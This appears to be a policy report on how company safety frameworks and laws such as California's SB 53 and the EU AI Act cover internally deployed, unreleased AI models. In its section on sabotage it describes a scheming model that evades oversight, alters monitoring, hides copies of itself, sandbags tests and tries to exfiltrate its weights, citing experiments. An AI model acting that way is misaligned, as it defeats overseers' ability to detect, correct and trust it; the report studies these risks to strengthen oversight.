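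However, OpenAI did not define "significant" or "substantial". A model that staff use only as a chatbot fits none of the four examples, although the general rule might still cover it. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, decides unclear cases.

OpenAI's coverage of updates is also limited. An update counts as an example if its gain in capability is *unexpectedly* large, so someone has to measure the gain, at least roughly, before the duty to test arises. OpenAI added that a fine-tuned, distilled or compressed version of a model below High will ordinarily need no extra safety measures unless there is reason to believe that its capability has risen significantly. Anthropic compared each model with the last one it had fully tested. OpenAI set no such baseline, so modest, expected gains could add up to a large one that only the general rule would cover.

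### When internal use called for safeguards against misalignment

Coverage by the framework means that OpenAI must test a system. The safeguards depend on which capability reaches High, as the next table shows.

| Capability at High | Security against theft | Safeguards against misuse | Safeguards against misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Yes | Before external deployment | None listed |
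| Cybersecurity | Yes | For external deployment | For large-scale internal deployment |
| AI self-improvement | Yes | None listed | None listed |

Stein-Perlman mainly criticized the rules on internal use because only cybersecurity clearly triggers safeguards against misalignment. He tentatively wished that internal deployment of models at High in self-improvement also triggered them. But he thought the framework was much better on this point than the beta, which had one sentence on alignment.

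OpenAI's list of safeguards for each threshold supports him, but other passages, read together, could extend the duty to self-improvement. OpenAI also stated a general rule that any covered system at High must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk before deployment. Covered systems include internal agents, and OpenAI wrote in an appendix that "several" of its tracked capabilities carry risks from misaligned models. However, OpenAI described no particular harm from self-improvement at High, so a safeguard against misalignment would have little stated risk to minimise. It described that level only as a sign that AI progress may be starting to accelerate, and said that the company should by then have invested heavily in safety and security.

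*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points to another possible route. OpenAI kept a list of "research categories", abilities that it was studying but did not yet formally track. One was long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out something like a cyberattack over many steps without human direction. If a model has this ability and also reaches High in any tracked category, the framework lists a report on safeguards against misalignment, but only as a "potential response". On that reading, self-improvement would count as one of the tracked categories. Stein-Perlman doubted whether or when OpenAI would measure long-range autonomy.

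Autonomy can also weaken the cybersecurity trigger. OpenAI named five claims that could show that a misaligned model is safe enough, and it needed one or more of them for each plausible route to harm:

- the model cannot carry out tasks autonomously;
- it consistently applies human values;
- it consistently follows instructions;
- people and other AI systems oversee it effectively;
- its restricted access prevents it from doing harm.

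If a model at High in cybersecurity could not act on its own, the first claim might satisfy the requirement without new monitoring. Stein-Perlman allowed for this, writing that the safeguards might apply only to models that also have long-range autonomy.

His criticism, as he carefully worded it, therefore holds. OpenAI might have applied the safeguards more widely, but cybersecurity was the only category in which it was clearly required to apply them. The omission matters because AI research is the work a company is most likely to give an unreleased model. A model reaches High in self-improvement when its effect, compared with 2024, is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI had to protect such a model from theft, but the list for that threshold did not require it to monitor what the model did to the company's code.

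OpenAI can answer that an assistant of this kind is not very dangerous, and Stein-Perlman himself thought that models below the threshold were not a worry in this respect. But the next threshold is fully automated AI research, and OpenAI set no further duty in the wide range between the two. A model that good at engineering may well also reach High in cybersecurity, and the safeguards would apply if a separate set of tests showed that it had.

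He also objected to the standard, because "sufficiently minimize" does not specify how much evidence is enough. OpenAI proposed to support some of the five claims with behavioural tests, including the record of earlier models. Stein-Perlman argued that such tests cannot give strong evidence about a model trying to deceive its testers, since it could behave well during testing and act harmfully on rare occasions later. This objection is strongest against the claims about values and instructions. Oversight and restricted access can work even if the model has bad aims, provided that the company tests them against a model trying to get round them. OpenAI suggested such tests for its monitors.

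### Google DeepMind's large internal deployments

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework introduced safety cases for all models that reached one of its thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), in a misuse category, which at the time included machine learning research. A safety case is a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable in a given use. *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) presents this as a more rigorous process, and for public releases it was. But a company body had to approve the safety case only before "general availability", defined as public deployment for production use without significant restrictions on users. The rule did not cover limited previews or staff use. Google's earlier framework, from the 2023 to 2024 generation, had included a rough outline of monitoring for internal access, but version 2.0 replaced the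 levels that contained it.

Version 2.0 included a separate, exploratory section on models that deliberately undermine human control. In it, Google proposed automated monitoring of such a model's written reasoning in "high-stakes deployments", but did not specify whether these included internal deployments. Google also noted in its list of future work, which AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) reproduces, that research-capable models may require measures beyond security and deployment safeguards.

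In version 3.0, Google extended safety case reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models that reach its thresholds for machine learning research and development. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, gave two reasons: a model with these abilities might act without direction, and the company would probably build it into its own process of developing and deploying AI. Staff must first develop safeguards, such as monitoring, audits, alignment training and limits on what the model can access. They then test these safeguards and write the safety case, which a governance body must find adequate before the deployment goes ahead.

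Google DeepMind also replaced "general availability" with "external deployments", which brought limited releases under the review. For chemical, biological, cyber and manipulation risks, however, it required deployment safeguards only for external use. OpenAI's rules for large-scale use by staff were nearly the reverse. They called for safeguards against misalignment even if a model was dangerous only in cybersecurity, which Google's did not. If a model was dangerous only because it could speed up AI research, OpenAI listed nothing beyond security until the model reached the Critical level, whereas Google called for a safety case.

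The wording of Google's lower research threshold in version 3.0 creates a timing problem. In version 2.0, a model reached the threshold if it "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development substantially. In version 3.0, the model must have "been used" in this way, and AI progress must already be speeding up as a result. Read literally, a new model that nobody has used yet cannot have reached the threshold, so Google could deploy it widely among its staff without a safety case and would need one only after progress had accelerated. Google probably did not intend this, because it also wrote that it determines whether a model "has met or will meet" a threshold, and it set its warning tests to go off early. The higher threshold does not have this problem because it depends on whether a model is able to fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities.

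A safety case for staff use also depends on someone discovering in time that the model needs one. Yet Google tied its full risk assessment to the first external deployment, which may come months after staff start using the model. Google can also track how much its models speed up its own research, and it wrote that it may use this information instead of test scores to trigger a warning. This only partly fills the gap, because the information also comes from models already in use.

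Google, like OpenAI, did not define how large a "large scale" deployment is. The term presumably covers an agent built into every engineer's tools but not an experimental agent used by a few researchers. Version 3.0 also ties Google's monitoring of models' reasoning more closely to staff use by referring to "high-stakes internal deployments". But Google labelled the whole section on misalignment "illustrative only" and attached no conditions for acceptable risk to it.

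### What the companies would disclose

Public reporting still depended on release. Anthropic promised to publish summaries of its capability and safeguard reports when it deployed a model. If it trained a model without deploying it publicly, or deployed it only to a limited group, it said it would "likely" share the evaluation details with a US government body instead. It promised to notify the government whenever a model needed more than ASL-2 protection, whether or not it released the model.

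Google DeepMind aimed to inform government authorities if a model that had reached one of its thresholds posed an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety. A model with adequate safeguards would not meet that condition, however capable it was.

OpenAI promised to publish information about its test results for "major deployments" but did not specify whether an internal deployment could count as major. When it announced the framework, it described the practice as publishing findings with each frontier model release. Employees could request a summary of the test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, subject to limits for highly sensitive information. They could therefore learn that an agent they were already using had reached High without any assurance that the public would be told.

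## The argument that the danger can come before release (2025)

Two publications in early 2025 argued that a framework should cover models that nobody outside the company can use. METR published the short essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* on 17 January. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a long primer by Stix and colleagues for Apollo Research, followed on 16 April, the day after OpenAI published Version 2 of its framework.

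METR argued that a powerful AI model can harm people who never use it, while it is still inside the company. It contrasted this with the danger from ordinary products. Manufacturers crash-test cars and check toys for choking hazards before sale because the main danger is to the customer. Testing AI models before release makes sense on the same grounds if most of the harm would come from malicious customers or mass adoption. METR compared AI developers to researchers who study dangerous pathogens and must take strong security measures long before anyone applies their work.

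The essay describes three ways harm could occur before release: theft of the model, misuse by employees, and harmful action by the model itself. Stix and colleagues focused on the third and added a fourth, faster AI research out of public view. A test early enough to address one of these risks can be too late for another.

### Theft of the weights

A trained model is a set of files. An attacker who copies them can run the model on other machines, where the developer's filters and logs no longer apply, and can retrain it so that it stops refusing harmful requests. The developer cannot take the copy back. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) points out that the attacker might use the model for cyberattacks or weapons work, or to automate AI research.

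None of this requires anyone at the company to use the model. METR noted that training is much harder to reverse than use. If a company withdraws a product or stops its staff from using a model, the risks of that use end. But once the model exists, someone can steal it, even if training has stopped and the files are only in storage.

A test is therefore fully useful against theft only if the company runs it during training, before the model becomes more dangerous than the company's security can handle. A later test can still prompt the company to improve its security or delete the weights, but it cannot undo a theft.

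The danger before release is the best argument for testing checkpoints, although that period may not add much to the risk of theft. Delaney and colleagues think an unreleased model is probably no easier to steal than a released one, and possibly harder, so they do not consider thieves who have no inside help. They are probably right about the difficulty, but an unreleased model is usually more capable than the public one, so its theft would do more damage. If the company does not test the new model until launch, it may also spend months protecting that model only as well as the weaker one before it.

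### Misuse by people inside the company

Delaney and colleagues analyse insider threats in terms of means, motive and opportunity. An unreleased model, especially a helpful-only version, can provide the means, and weak monitoring provides the opportunity. METR considered employees who misuse a model for ideological or practical reasons, and added that society probably does not want a few individuals to decide in secret how to use an extremely powerful system.

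Stix and colleagues described an extreme case in which an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to their company's next model and gradually begin to use it for their own ends. Coups have traditionally needed many conspirators, but a small group with a highly capable AI system might carry one out without them. The scenario is hypothetical and assumes AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as political persuasion and cyber operations.

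Their real example is far less serious than a catastrophe. The press reported, and an xAI engineer seemed to confirm, that the system prompt of xAI's Grok 3 chatbot at one point included instructions to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. A system prompt is text that precedes every conversation and guides the model's behaviour. The case suggests how easily someone with the right access can change what a model does.

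A test meant to prevent insider misuse needs to happen before staff start using the model. It can then show how much the model would help someone do harm, and the company can decide who gets access and how closely to monitor them. By the time of release, staff may have had the model for months. The researchers who train the model can use it from the first checkpoint, so for them the test would have to happen during training.

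A test of the model can't show which employee might misuse it, so it has to go together with vetting and logs.

### Sabotage by a misaligned model

Stix and colleagues worked this route out in the most detail. They use the term "scheming" for an AI system that covertly and strategically pursues aims its developers did not intend. In their main example, a model becomes dangerous gradually:

1. The company gives a model the broad task of improving AI research. The model cuts the cost of training to a third, and the company gives it more resources and autonomy.
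2. The model runs into obstacles, such as ethics reviews, legal checks and people who want to change its goal.
3. Quietly getting round an obstacle brings better results. Because the company rewards results, it also reinforces this behaviour.
4. The model begins to seek resources and avoid oversight in general. It might alter monitoring systems, hide copies of itself, sabotage safety research or plant flaws in the next model.
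5. By the time anyone notices, copies of the model are at work throughout the company, and removing them all may be impossible.

Each step is plausible, but the argument holds only if all of them happen without anyone noticing. The evidence in April 2025 came from controlled experiments. In some of these, leading models had introduced subtle mistakes into their answers, tried to disable oversight, and tried to copy what they believed were their own weights to outside servers. Stix and colleagues called the scheming seen so far "incompetent", so the experiments were evidence that models might attempt such things, but not that they would succeed. The incidents of 2026 added evidence from real systems.

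A test is useful only if it happens before the company connects the model to important systems, which usually means before staff use it. Release makes little difference, because customers typically give a model much less access to the company's systems than staff do. METR warned that the danger could arise even earlier, during training or fine-tuning, so a model trained in a poorly isolated environment would need testing by then.

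Even a well-timed test may miss dangerous abilities, since a scheming model could deliberately score badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Stix and colleagues wanted companies to test for scheming before internal deployment, because the results of other tests are hard to trust otherwise. They also wanted "control evaluations", in which testers assume that the model is trying to get round the safeguards and check whether it can.

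Delaney and colleagues expect the argument for a model's safety to change over time. A company can rely on a model's lack of ability only until the models improve. It can rely on monitoring for longer if it regularly tries to defeat it. They think most of the argument will eventually have to rest on evidence about the model's aims, which is hard to get because models sometimes pretend to share their developers' aims.

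### Faster research out of public view

In the fourth route, a company uses its best model to speed up its research, gets a better model sooner, and then uses that model for the research too. This can happen without theft or a misaligned model.

Stix and colleagues illustrated this with a short calculation. They took an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given performance to a third each year, and supposed that an AI system raised this threefold yearly gain to ninefold. The gain after *t* years would then be 9^*t*, which reaches 3 when *t* is one half, so the company would make a year's worth of progress in six months.

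The paper describes this as tripling the rate of progress, but because the gains compound, raising the yearly gain from 3-fold to 9-fold (3²) only doubles the speed. Tripling the speed would make the yearly gain 27-fold (3³), and a year's progress would take four months. The calculation illustrates the mechanism but is not a forecast. It keeps the acceleration constant, although the worry is that each new model would increase it, and it leaves out any shortage of computing power for experiments.

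The harm comes partly from surprise, because governments and the public judge progress mainly by the models they can see, and faster research would leave them less time to prepare for the others. It could also concentrate economic and political power in one company before anyone outside noticed. Kwon and Casper argue that internal deployment is "upstream" of release, because what a company does with its internal models determines which models it releases and when. On this view, outsiders have a reason to care about internal use even if every released model is safe.

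Companies may also have a reason to widen the gap, because a model that speeds up AI research would help competitors if they could buy access to it. Stix and colleagues give the example of Safe Superintelligence, whose only planned product is a superintelligent system and which will therefore probably keep all its earlier models to itself.

The evidence for a growing gap was still thin. Delaney and colleagues think that periods of purely internal use have become shorter since GPT-4's six months. In their 2026 example, Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. But a shorter period can include just as much progress if research has become faster.

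On this route, a test helps only if it comes before staff use the model for research, and each new model in the loop needs its own test. By the time the company releases a model, it might have built several more. Testing also helps little unless someone outside the company learns the results, so the duty to publish matters more on this route than on the others.

### What Apollo Research recommended

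Stix and colleagues made five recommendations, the first of which concerned safety frameworks. Companies would test for dangerous capabilities, scheming and control before deploying a model internally, and the results would determine the safeguards required for staff to use it. In the most extreme case, the company would not deploy the model internally.

Each company would also write a policy on who could use an internal model and for what. It might give security researchers full access and the sales team none. The policy would treat AI systems as users too, and might limit how much critical code a model could write on its own.

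The third recommendation was oversight by two bodies. A team of employees would run the tests and apply the restrictions, and a separate board would decide whether the deployment could go ahead. The authors preferred a board of outside experts, who would have fewer conflicts of interest.

Fourth, the company would prepare a system card before internal deployment and give it to the staff who would use the model and to selected government agencies. The general public would get only an outline of the safety practices, partly to avoid encouraging a race between companies. METR wanted more openness. It accepted that some details should stay secret, but argued that the public should know what measures a company was taking and that independent experts should examine them.

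The last recommendation was to plan with governments for disasters that got past the other measures.

Regulators in other industries already act before a product reaches the public. In the United States, a company needs a special certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration before it can test-fly an experimental aircraft. Stix and colleagues found similar early controls on dangerous pathogens and new chemicals. They considered these closer to AI than aviation is, because the harm from a plane crash usually stays local. They wrote their own AI proposals for companies to adopt. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), it was still an open question whether the European Union's AI Act covered internal use.

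Work in 2026 examined in more detail what companies should report. Charnock and colleagues sorted the information into four categories (capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance) and weighed the benefits and risks of disclosing each. Delaney and colleagues proposed that companies file a report whenever they internally deploy a substantially more capable or riskier model. If a change invalidated the existing safety case, the company would have 14 days to update it. Delaney and colleagues wanted detailed information about insider threats to go only to regulators, because a malicious employee could use it as a guide.

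### What companies told the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies and surveys them about their practices. The survey for its *AI Safety Index* (2025) included three questions on "broad" internal deployment, defined as access by many teams for normal use, as distinct from access by the teams that test or develop a model.

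One question was whether outside safety tests came before or after broad internal deployment. Companies could answer "before", "after", "partial" or "other". "Partial" meant that all outside tests of cyber-offence, scheming and situational awareness (roughly, a model's grasp of its own circumstances) had come before that deployment.

Another question was what level of safety testing the company required for broad internal deployment. The options were:

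- no formal risk management requirements;
- formal risk management, with less stringent requirements than for external deployment;
- formal risk management, with the same requirements as for external deployment for certain risks;
- the same risk management effort for internal and external deployment;
- other.

The third question listed safeguards, such as keeping logs for 30 days and monitoring internal use. Only three of the seven companies in the July 2025 edition answered the survey; Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek did not (Future of Life Institute, 2025). The table shows the three companies' answers on requirements and safeguards.

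| Company, July 2025 | Requirements for broad internal deployment | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu AI | Formal, but less stringent than for external deployment | Measures against misuse, limited access to helpful-only models, 30-day logs, analysis of all internal use, live monitoring |
| xAI | None | 30-day logs |
| OpenAI | Other: models at Critical, or forecast to reach it, need additional safeguards during development | Referred to its previous answer |

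Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined these three companies for the December 2025 edition. OpenAI answered that outside tests of GPT-5 were completed after broad internal deployment, and it repeated its July answer on requirements. The other companies' answers on outside tests included "before" and "partial". Their answers on requirements ranged from none at all to the same effort for internal and external deployment. One company described its approach to safeguards only as "nuanced" and dependent on the product, the use and the type of harm.

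OpenAI's answer on requirements mentioned only the Critical threshold, which it said none of its models had reached. It left out the parts of its framework that mattered most. Version 2 already covered significant internal agents, and at the High threshold in cybersecurity it called for safeguards against misalignment in large-scale internal deployment. Anyone who read only the survey would have thought OpenAI's rules on staff use were weaker than they were.

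OpenAI also reported that it gave outside testers early checkpoints of GPT-5 Thinking as well as the versions it considered for launch. But many of its own teams were using the model before those tests were complete, so testing a checkpoint does not guarantee that the results arrive before staff use begins.

OpenAI again answered "after" in the survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. By then it had begun monitoring its internal coding agents, and it wrote that at the High capability level in cybersecurity "internal deployment itself becomes a meaningful surface to consider". The institute recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks before broad internal use.

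These answers are weak evidence of what companies do. The introduction to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025) invited companies to "showcase" their practices, and the panel that graded them took the answers into account, so the companies had a reason to present themselves well. Unflattering answers, such as OpenAI's "after" and xAI's admission that it had no formal requirements, are therefore more believable than flattering ones.

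The question on timing also covered only outside tests of a company's most capable *public* model, so the answers give no information about models that were never released to the public. A company that answered "after" might have finished its own tests much earlier, and some of the outside tests could have started before broad use.

### Objections to testing earlier

A company could object that earlier tests cost too much and take too long. Its staff use the models to speed up research, so each week of waiting holds back more research as models improve. Stix and colleagues answer that their proposals rely on "tripwires", meaning that a company has to act only if a model reaches a specified level of danger. This saves the cost of unnecessary safeguards, but the company still has to pay for the tests that show whether the model has reached that level.

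Delaney and colleagues have a better answer on cost, although it concerns reports more than tests. Under their proposal, reports would be more detailed when a model's capability or risk had grown more, and the company could reuse recent results from expensive studies if they were still valid. Adding a single tool would not require a new report, but quarterly reports would catch small changes that added up.

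They also cite Anthropic's 24-hour review before internal deployment. Staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before its announcement, so a one-day delay is about 2% of that period. A day is enough for automated tests but not for long studies of how much a model helps people, so a short review can only be a first check.

Another objection is that tests of unfinished models reveal little. This is a good reason not to treat a low score as proof of safety, since a dangerous ability may appear later in training. But a high score is still a useful warning, because further training is unlikely to make a dangerous model harmless. The objection is weak against testing before staff use, because a model good enough for employees to work with is good enough to test. METR also wanted companies to forecast their next models' abilities and avoid building any they could not handle safely.

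Anthropic argued for lighter controls on internal use partly because employees are few, known and vetted, and other companies can make the same argument. Vetting reduces the risk of misuse, but it does nothing about a misaligned model and gives little protection against outside hackers. Internal users are not always few, since a company may give access to all its staff and even to contractors. Stix and colleagues also argue that companies have less incentive to invest in safeguards for internal use, because customers never see the results.

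The strongest objection is that companies learn from using their models. Some faults appear only in real work, so a ban on using a model before every test is complete could leave them undiscovered until release. Stix and colleagues themselves give an example in favour of early use, calling OpenAI's cautious approach to Voice Engine, its voice-generation system, "commendable". OpenAI finished the system in late 2022 and used the prototype for safety research for more than a year before making it available outside the company.

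METR's minimum demand allows this kind of learning, because METR asks for tests before *widespread* internal use. A small team could try the model first, without access to critical systems, and the company could finish the main tests before giving it to everyone else. It is hard to decide when limited use has become widespread, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind also left this open when they wrote of "large-scale" internal deployment. The number of users is easy to count but is a poor measure of the risk of sabotage, because one agent that can change the company's training code may be more dangerous than a chatbot that a thousand employees use.

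## How far the laws reach unreleased models (2025 and 2026)

Until 2025, companies' safety frameworks were promises, and breaking them was usually not illegal. The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models began to apply in August 2025, and California enacted a law on frontier models the following month. Both require companies to document how they manage risk before and after release. Neither sets a date or an amount of training at which a company must test an unfinished model. California's law explicitly mentions use by a company's own staff, but the AI Act does not, and lawyers disagree about how much of a company's internal work the Act covers.

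### California makes the framework binding

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, concerns models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties fall on "large frontier developers", which had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year, counting their affiliates. Such a company must publish a framework and comply with it. The law lists ten subjects for the framework, and three of them bear directly on models that nobody outside the company can use:

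- how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model "or use it extensively internally";
- how it protects unreleased weights from theft or tampering, by insiders as well as outsiders;
- how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets round oversight.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a company's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Because the definition includes development and storage,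 it covers risks from models that are still being trained or are only stored.

The framework only has to describe the company's approach to each subject. The legislature did not specify which tests to run, how often to run them, or what result should bar staff from using a model. It also did not define "extensively", so a company could probably satisfy the first item by writing that a committee reviews each model before extensive internal use.

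Unlike the voluntary frameworks, California's law is enforceable. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation if a company fails to follow its own framework. That is less than 0.2% of yearly revenue for any company large enough to be covered, so the embarrassment of a lawsuit may matter more than the fine. The law also gives companies a reason to write "may" instead of "will", because they can now be penalized for breaking a promise and vague promises are hard to break. A company can drop a promise altogether if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days.

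The duties begin at different moments and have different audiences.

| Duty under SB 53 | When it falls due | Who learns the result |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a framework | At all times, with a review at least once a year | The public |
| Summarise assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets | The state's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
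| Report a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The same office, or another suitable authority in the 24-hour cases |
| Publish a report on a particular model | When the company makes a new or substantially modified model available to a third party | The public |

The quarterly summaries are the only regular reports on staff use that the law requires. They cover "any assessment" the company has made, so their value depends on how often it makes one. They may also arrive after the internal use has ended, since a period as long as Mythos Preview's six weeks could begin and end between two summaries. The office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from California's public records law.

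SB 53 requires the public report only when a company deploys a model, which the law defines as making it available to a third party. Access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model does not count as deployment. A company can therefore let outside evaluators test a model, and let its own staff use it for a year, without having to publish the report.

### When a training run produces a "frontier model"

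It is unclear when SB 53 starts to cover an unfinished model. The law defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. Read narrowly, this covers a model only once training ends. On a looser reading, a model qualifies as soon as its training run passes the threshold, which would be a quarter of the way through a run that uses four times that amount.

On a third reading, a model counts as a frontier model from the first day of training. The definition of a frontier *developer* includes anyone who has "initiated the training of" a frontier model and intends to use enough computation to meet the threshold, which suggests that the legislature saw it as a frontier model from the start. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning also count towards the total, so a model that ends pretraining at 8 × 10^25 operations could become a frontier model partway through post-training.

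The choice makes little difference for testing, since SB 53 does not require a test at any of these points. It makes more difference for incident reports, which a developer owes only on frontier models. The state's reporting form must record whether an incident involved internal use, so the legislature clearly had such incidents in mind, but it defined them narrowly. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The theft of an unreleased model would therefore not be reportable until someone was harmed, even though theft is one of the main reasons to test a model before release.

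Deception counts if a model uses it to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The law sensibly excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it, since a company would otherwise have to report its safety team's successful experiments. The exclusion does not clearly cover a model that deceives its testers during an evaluation of something else.

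Employees may be the only people who see what an unreleased model does. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger, or a violation of the law, to the attorney general or a federal authority. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally and monthly updates on any investigation. These protections don't cover an engineer who only uses the model, but California's general whistleblower law still protects reports of violations.

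### New York and Congress

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. As amended in 2026, it closely follows California's SB 53. Both laws require a company's framework to address the risk from internal use, but neither requires a particular test before staff start using a model.

Bills in Congress would go further, though none had become law by early December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, while a discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Only the SAFE AI Act would clearly let the government see models before the question of release approval arises.

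### Placing a model on the European market

The AI Act regulates AI much as other EU laws regulate products. Its duties for general-purpose models fall on the "provider", the company that places a model on the EU market. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company does this when it first makes the model available in the Union, for instance as a download or through a cloud service. Using the model in the company's own processes can also count, if those processes are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights.

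Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce the risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

Whether the Act covers a frontier model that only staff use depends partly on recital 97, one of its opening explanatory paragraphs. As the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces it, the recital exempts a company's own model from the duties if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to serving others and do not affect people's rights. It adds that models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant obligations. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) treats the absence of systemic risk as a third condition, so a company cannot use the exemption for a frontier model.

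This does not establish that the law covers models used only inside the company, because a recital helps courts interpret a law but cannot create a duty by itself. The Commission's sentence also concerns a model built into a system that the company has made available or "put into service", so someone still has to show that staff use counts as either. The same recital excludes models used solely for research, development and prototyping before they are placed on the market.

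*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum for Apollo Research, argues that using an AI system only inside a company can count as putting it into service. The Act defines putting a system into service as supplying it for first use, either to someone else or "for own use in the Union", for its intended purpose. On this reading, a company that gave an unreleased coding agent to its engineers in Dublin would have put the agent into service. The argument would be much harder to make if only engineers in San Francisco used it.

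Pistillo therefore examines three other grounds on which the Act could apply: whether a company places a system on the market, where the people or organisations using it are located, and whether anyone uses its output in the Union. The third could cover some work done in San Francisco, but these provisions concern AI *systems*, meaning models together with the software around them, while the duties on systemic risk concern *models*. Pistillo considers models separately and concludes that internal deployment arguably triggers the Act, unless a company developed and deployed the model solely for scientific research and development. He calls the question open and presents this as the most coherent reading of provisions that seem to conflict.

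His distinction between two legal questions is useful even if his conclusion is wrong. The first is whether the Act covers a model that a company never releases. The second, which has a much clearer answer, is what a company must do while developing a model that it does release.

### The Code of Practice during development

In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts, to show companies one way of meeting their duties. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* applies to models with systemic risk. The chapter's signatories, who include OpenAI and Anthropic, accept that they should assess and reduce risks throughout a model's lifecycle, including before it reaches the market.

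Signatories commit to two kinds of assessment. In a full assessment, the company identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. The company must do a full assessment at least before it puts the model on the market, and must assess the model again if later changes undermine the conclusions.

During development, signatories also run "lighter-touch" evaluations at trigger points that they choose and justify in their frameworks. These can be automated tests, and they need not meet the Code's quality standards for full evaluations. The drafters suggested six kinds of trigger:

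| Basis for a trigger point | An example of what a company might choose |
|---|---|
| Time | A test every three months |
| Training compute | A test whenever compute has doubled |
| Stage of development | A test after pretraining and again after reinforcement learning |
| User access | A test before the first staff team gets the model |
| Inference compute | A test when the model may reason for ten times as long |
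| Affordances (what the model can act on) | A test before the model gets write access to training code |

The examples are hypothetical, but they show that the Code's list is much wider than the compute schedules of 2023. The last two rows cover gains in ability that create no new checkpoint. Staff access fits in the fourth row.

The list's weakness is that it is optional. Signatories must conduct these evaluations at "appropriate" trigger points, but the list does not require them to choose one during a training run or when staff begin using the model. If a company chose badly, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, could object that its triggers were not appropriate, but it would have no fixed interval to cite.

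A bad result can in principle stop a training run. Pistillo quotes a measure under which signatories continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. Under the chapter, signatories should also describe how they will handle each risk at successive tiers of capability, and estimate when a model will exceed the highest tier reached so far.

The AI Act requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the 10^25 threshold, or of learning that it will. The Code then gives the provider four weeks to confirm its framework, and in any case requires confirmation at least two weeks before the model is placed on the market. A company planning a very large run knows from the start that it will pass the threshold, so it might have to confirm its framework within six weeks of making that plan, while the model is still in training.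 Nothing in SB 53 comes as close to a fixed deadline during training, although a company can meet this one with a document and no test results.

The EU's AI Office receives the company's reports on its models, which describe how each model has been used, including to develop other models. Officials can therefore learn about staff use of a model that is heading for release, but they may not learn about a model that the company intends to use only internally. The public has no right to the full reports.

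### The research exemption

The AI Act has two exclusions for research. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. Article 2(6) excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development.

Article 2(8) is the more obvious obstacle for regulators when a model causes harm during a test. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews in October 2026 that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", in comments reproduced in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). In his view, lawmakers never foresaw agents escaping from tests, and it would be a stretch to treat an escape as putting an agent into service.

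An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act would become enforceable once a model escaped and affected the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison explains why someone should have the power to intervene, but it doesn't show that the Act grants that power. The Act's duties depend on *placing* a model on the market, and no one has placed a model on the European market just because it damages a company doing business there. Article 2(8) excludes testing in real-world conditions from its exemption, which might help the Commission. But the Act uses that phrase for deliberate trials outside a laboratory, and an accidental break-out doesn't fit that description well.

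The Commission has a stronger argument for models that reach the market. It told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the duties on systemic risk apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". On this view, once a company releases a model, the Act covers its whole history, and the AI Office can ask whether the company assessed the model's risks properly during training. This is compatible with the official's promise not to enforce during testing, since the company would answer for its conduct later. But it leaves out models that a company abandons or keeps for itself.

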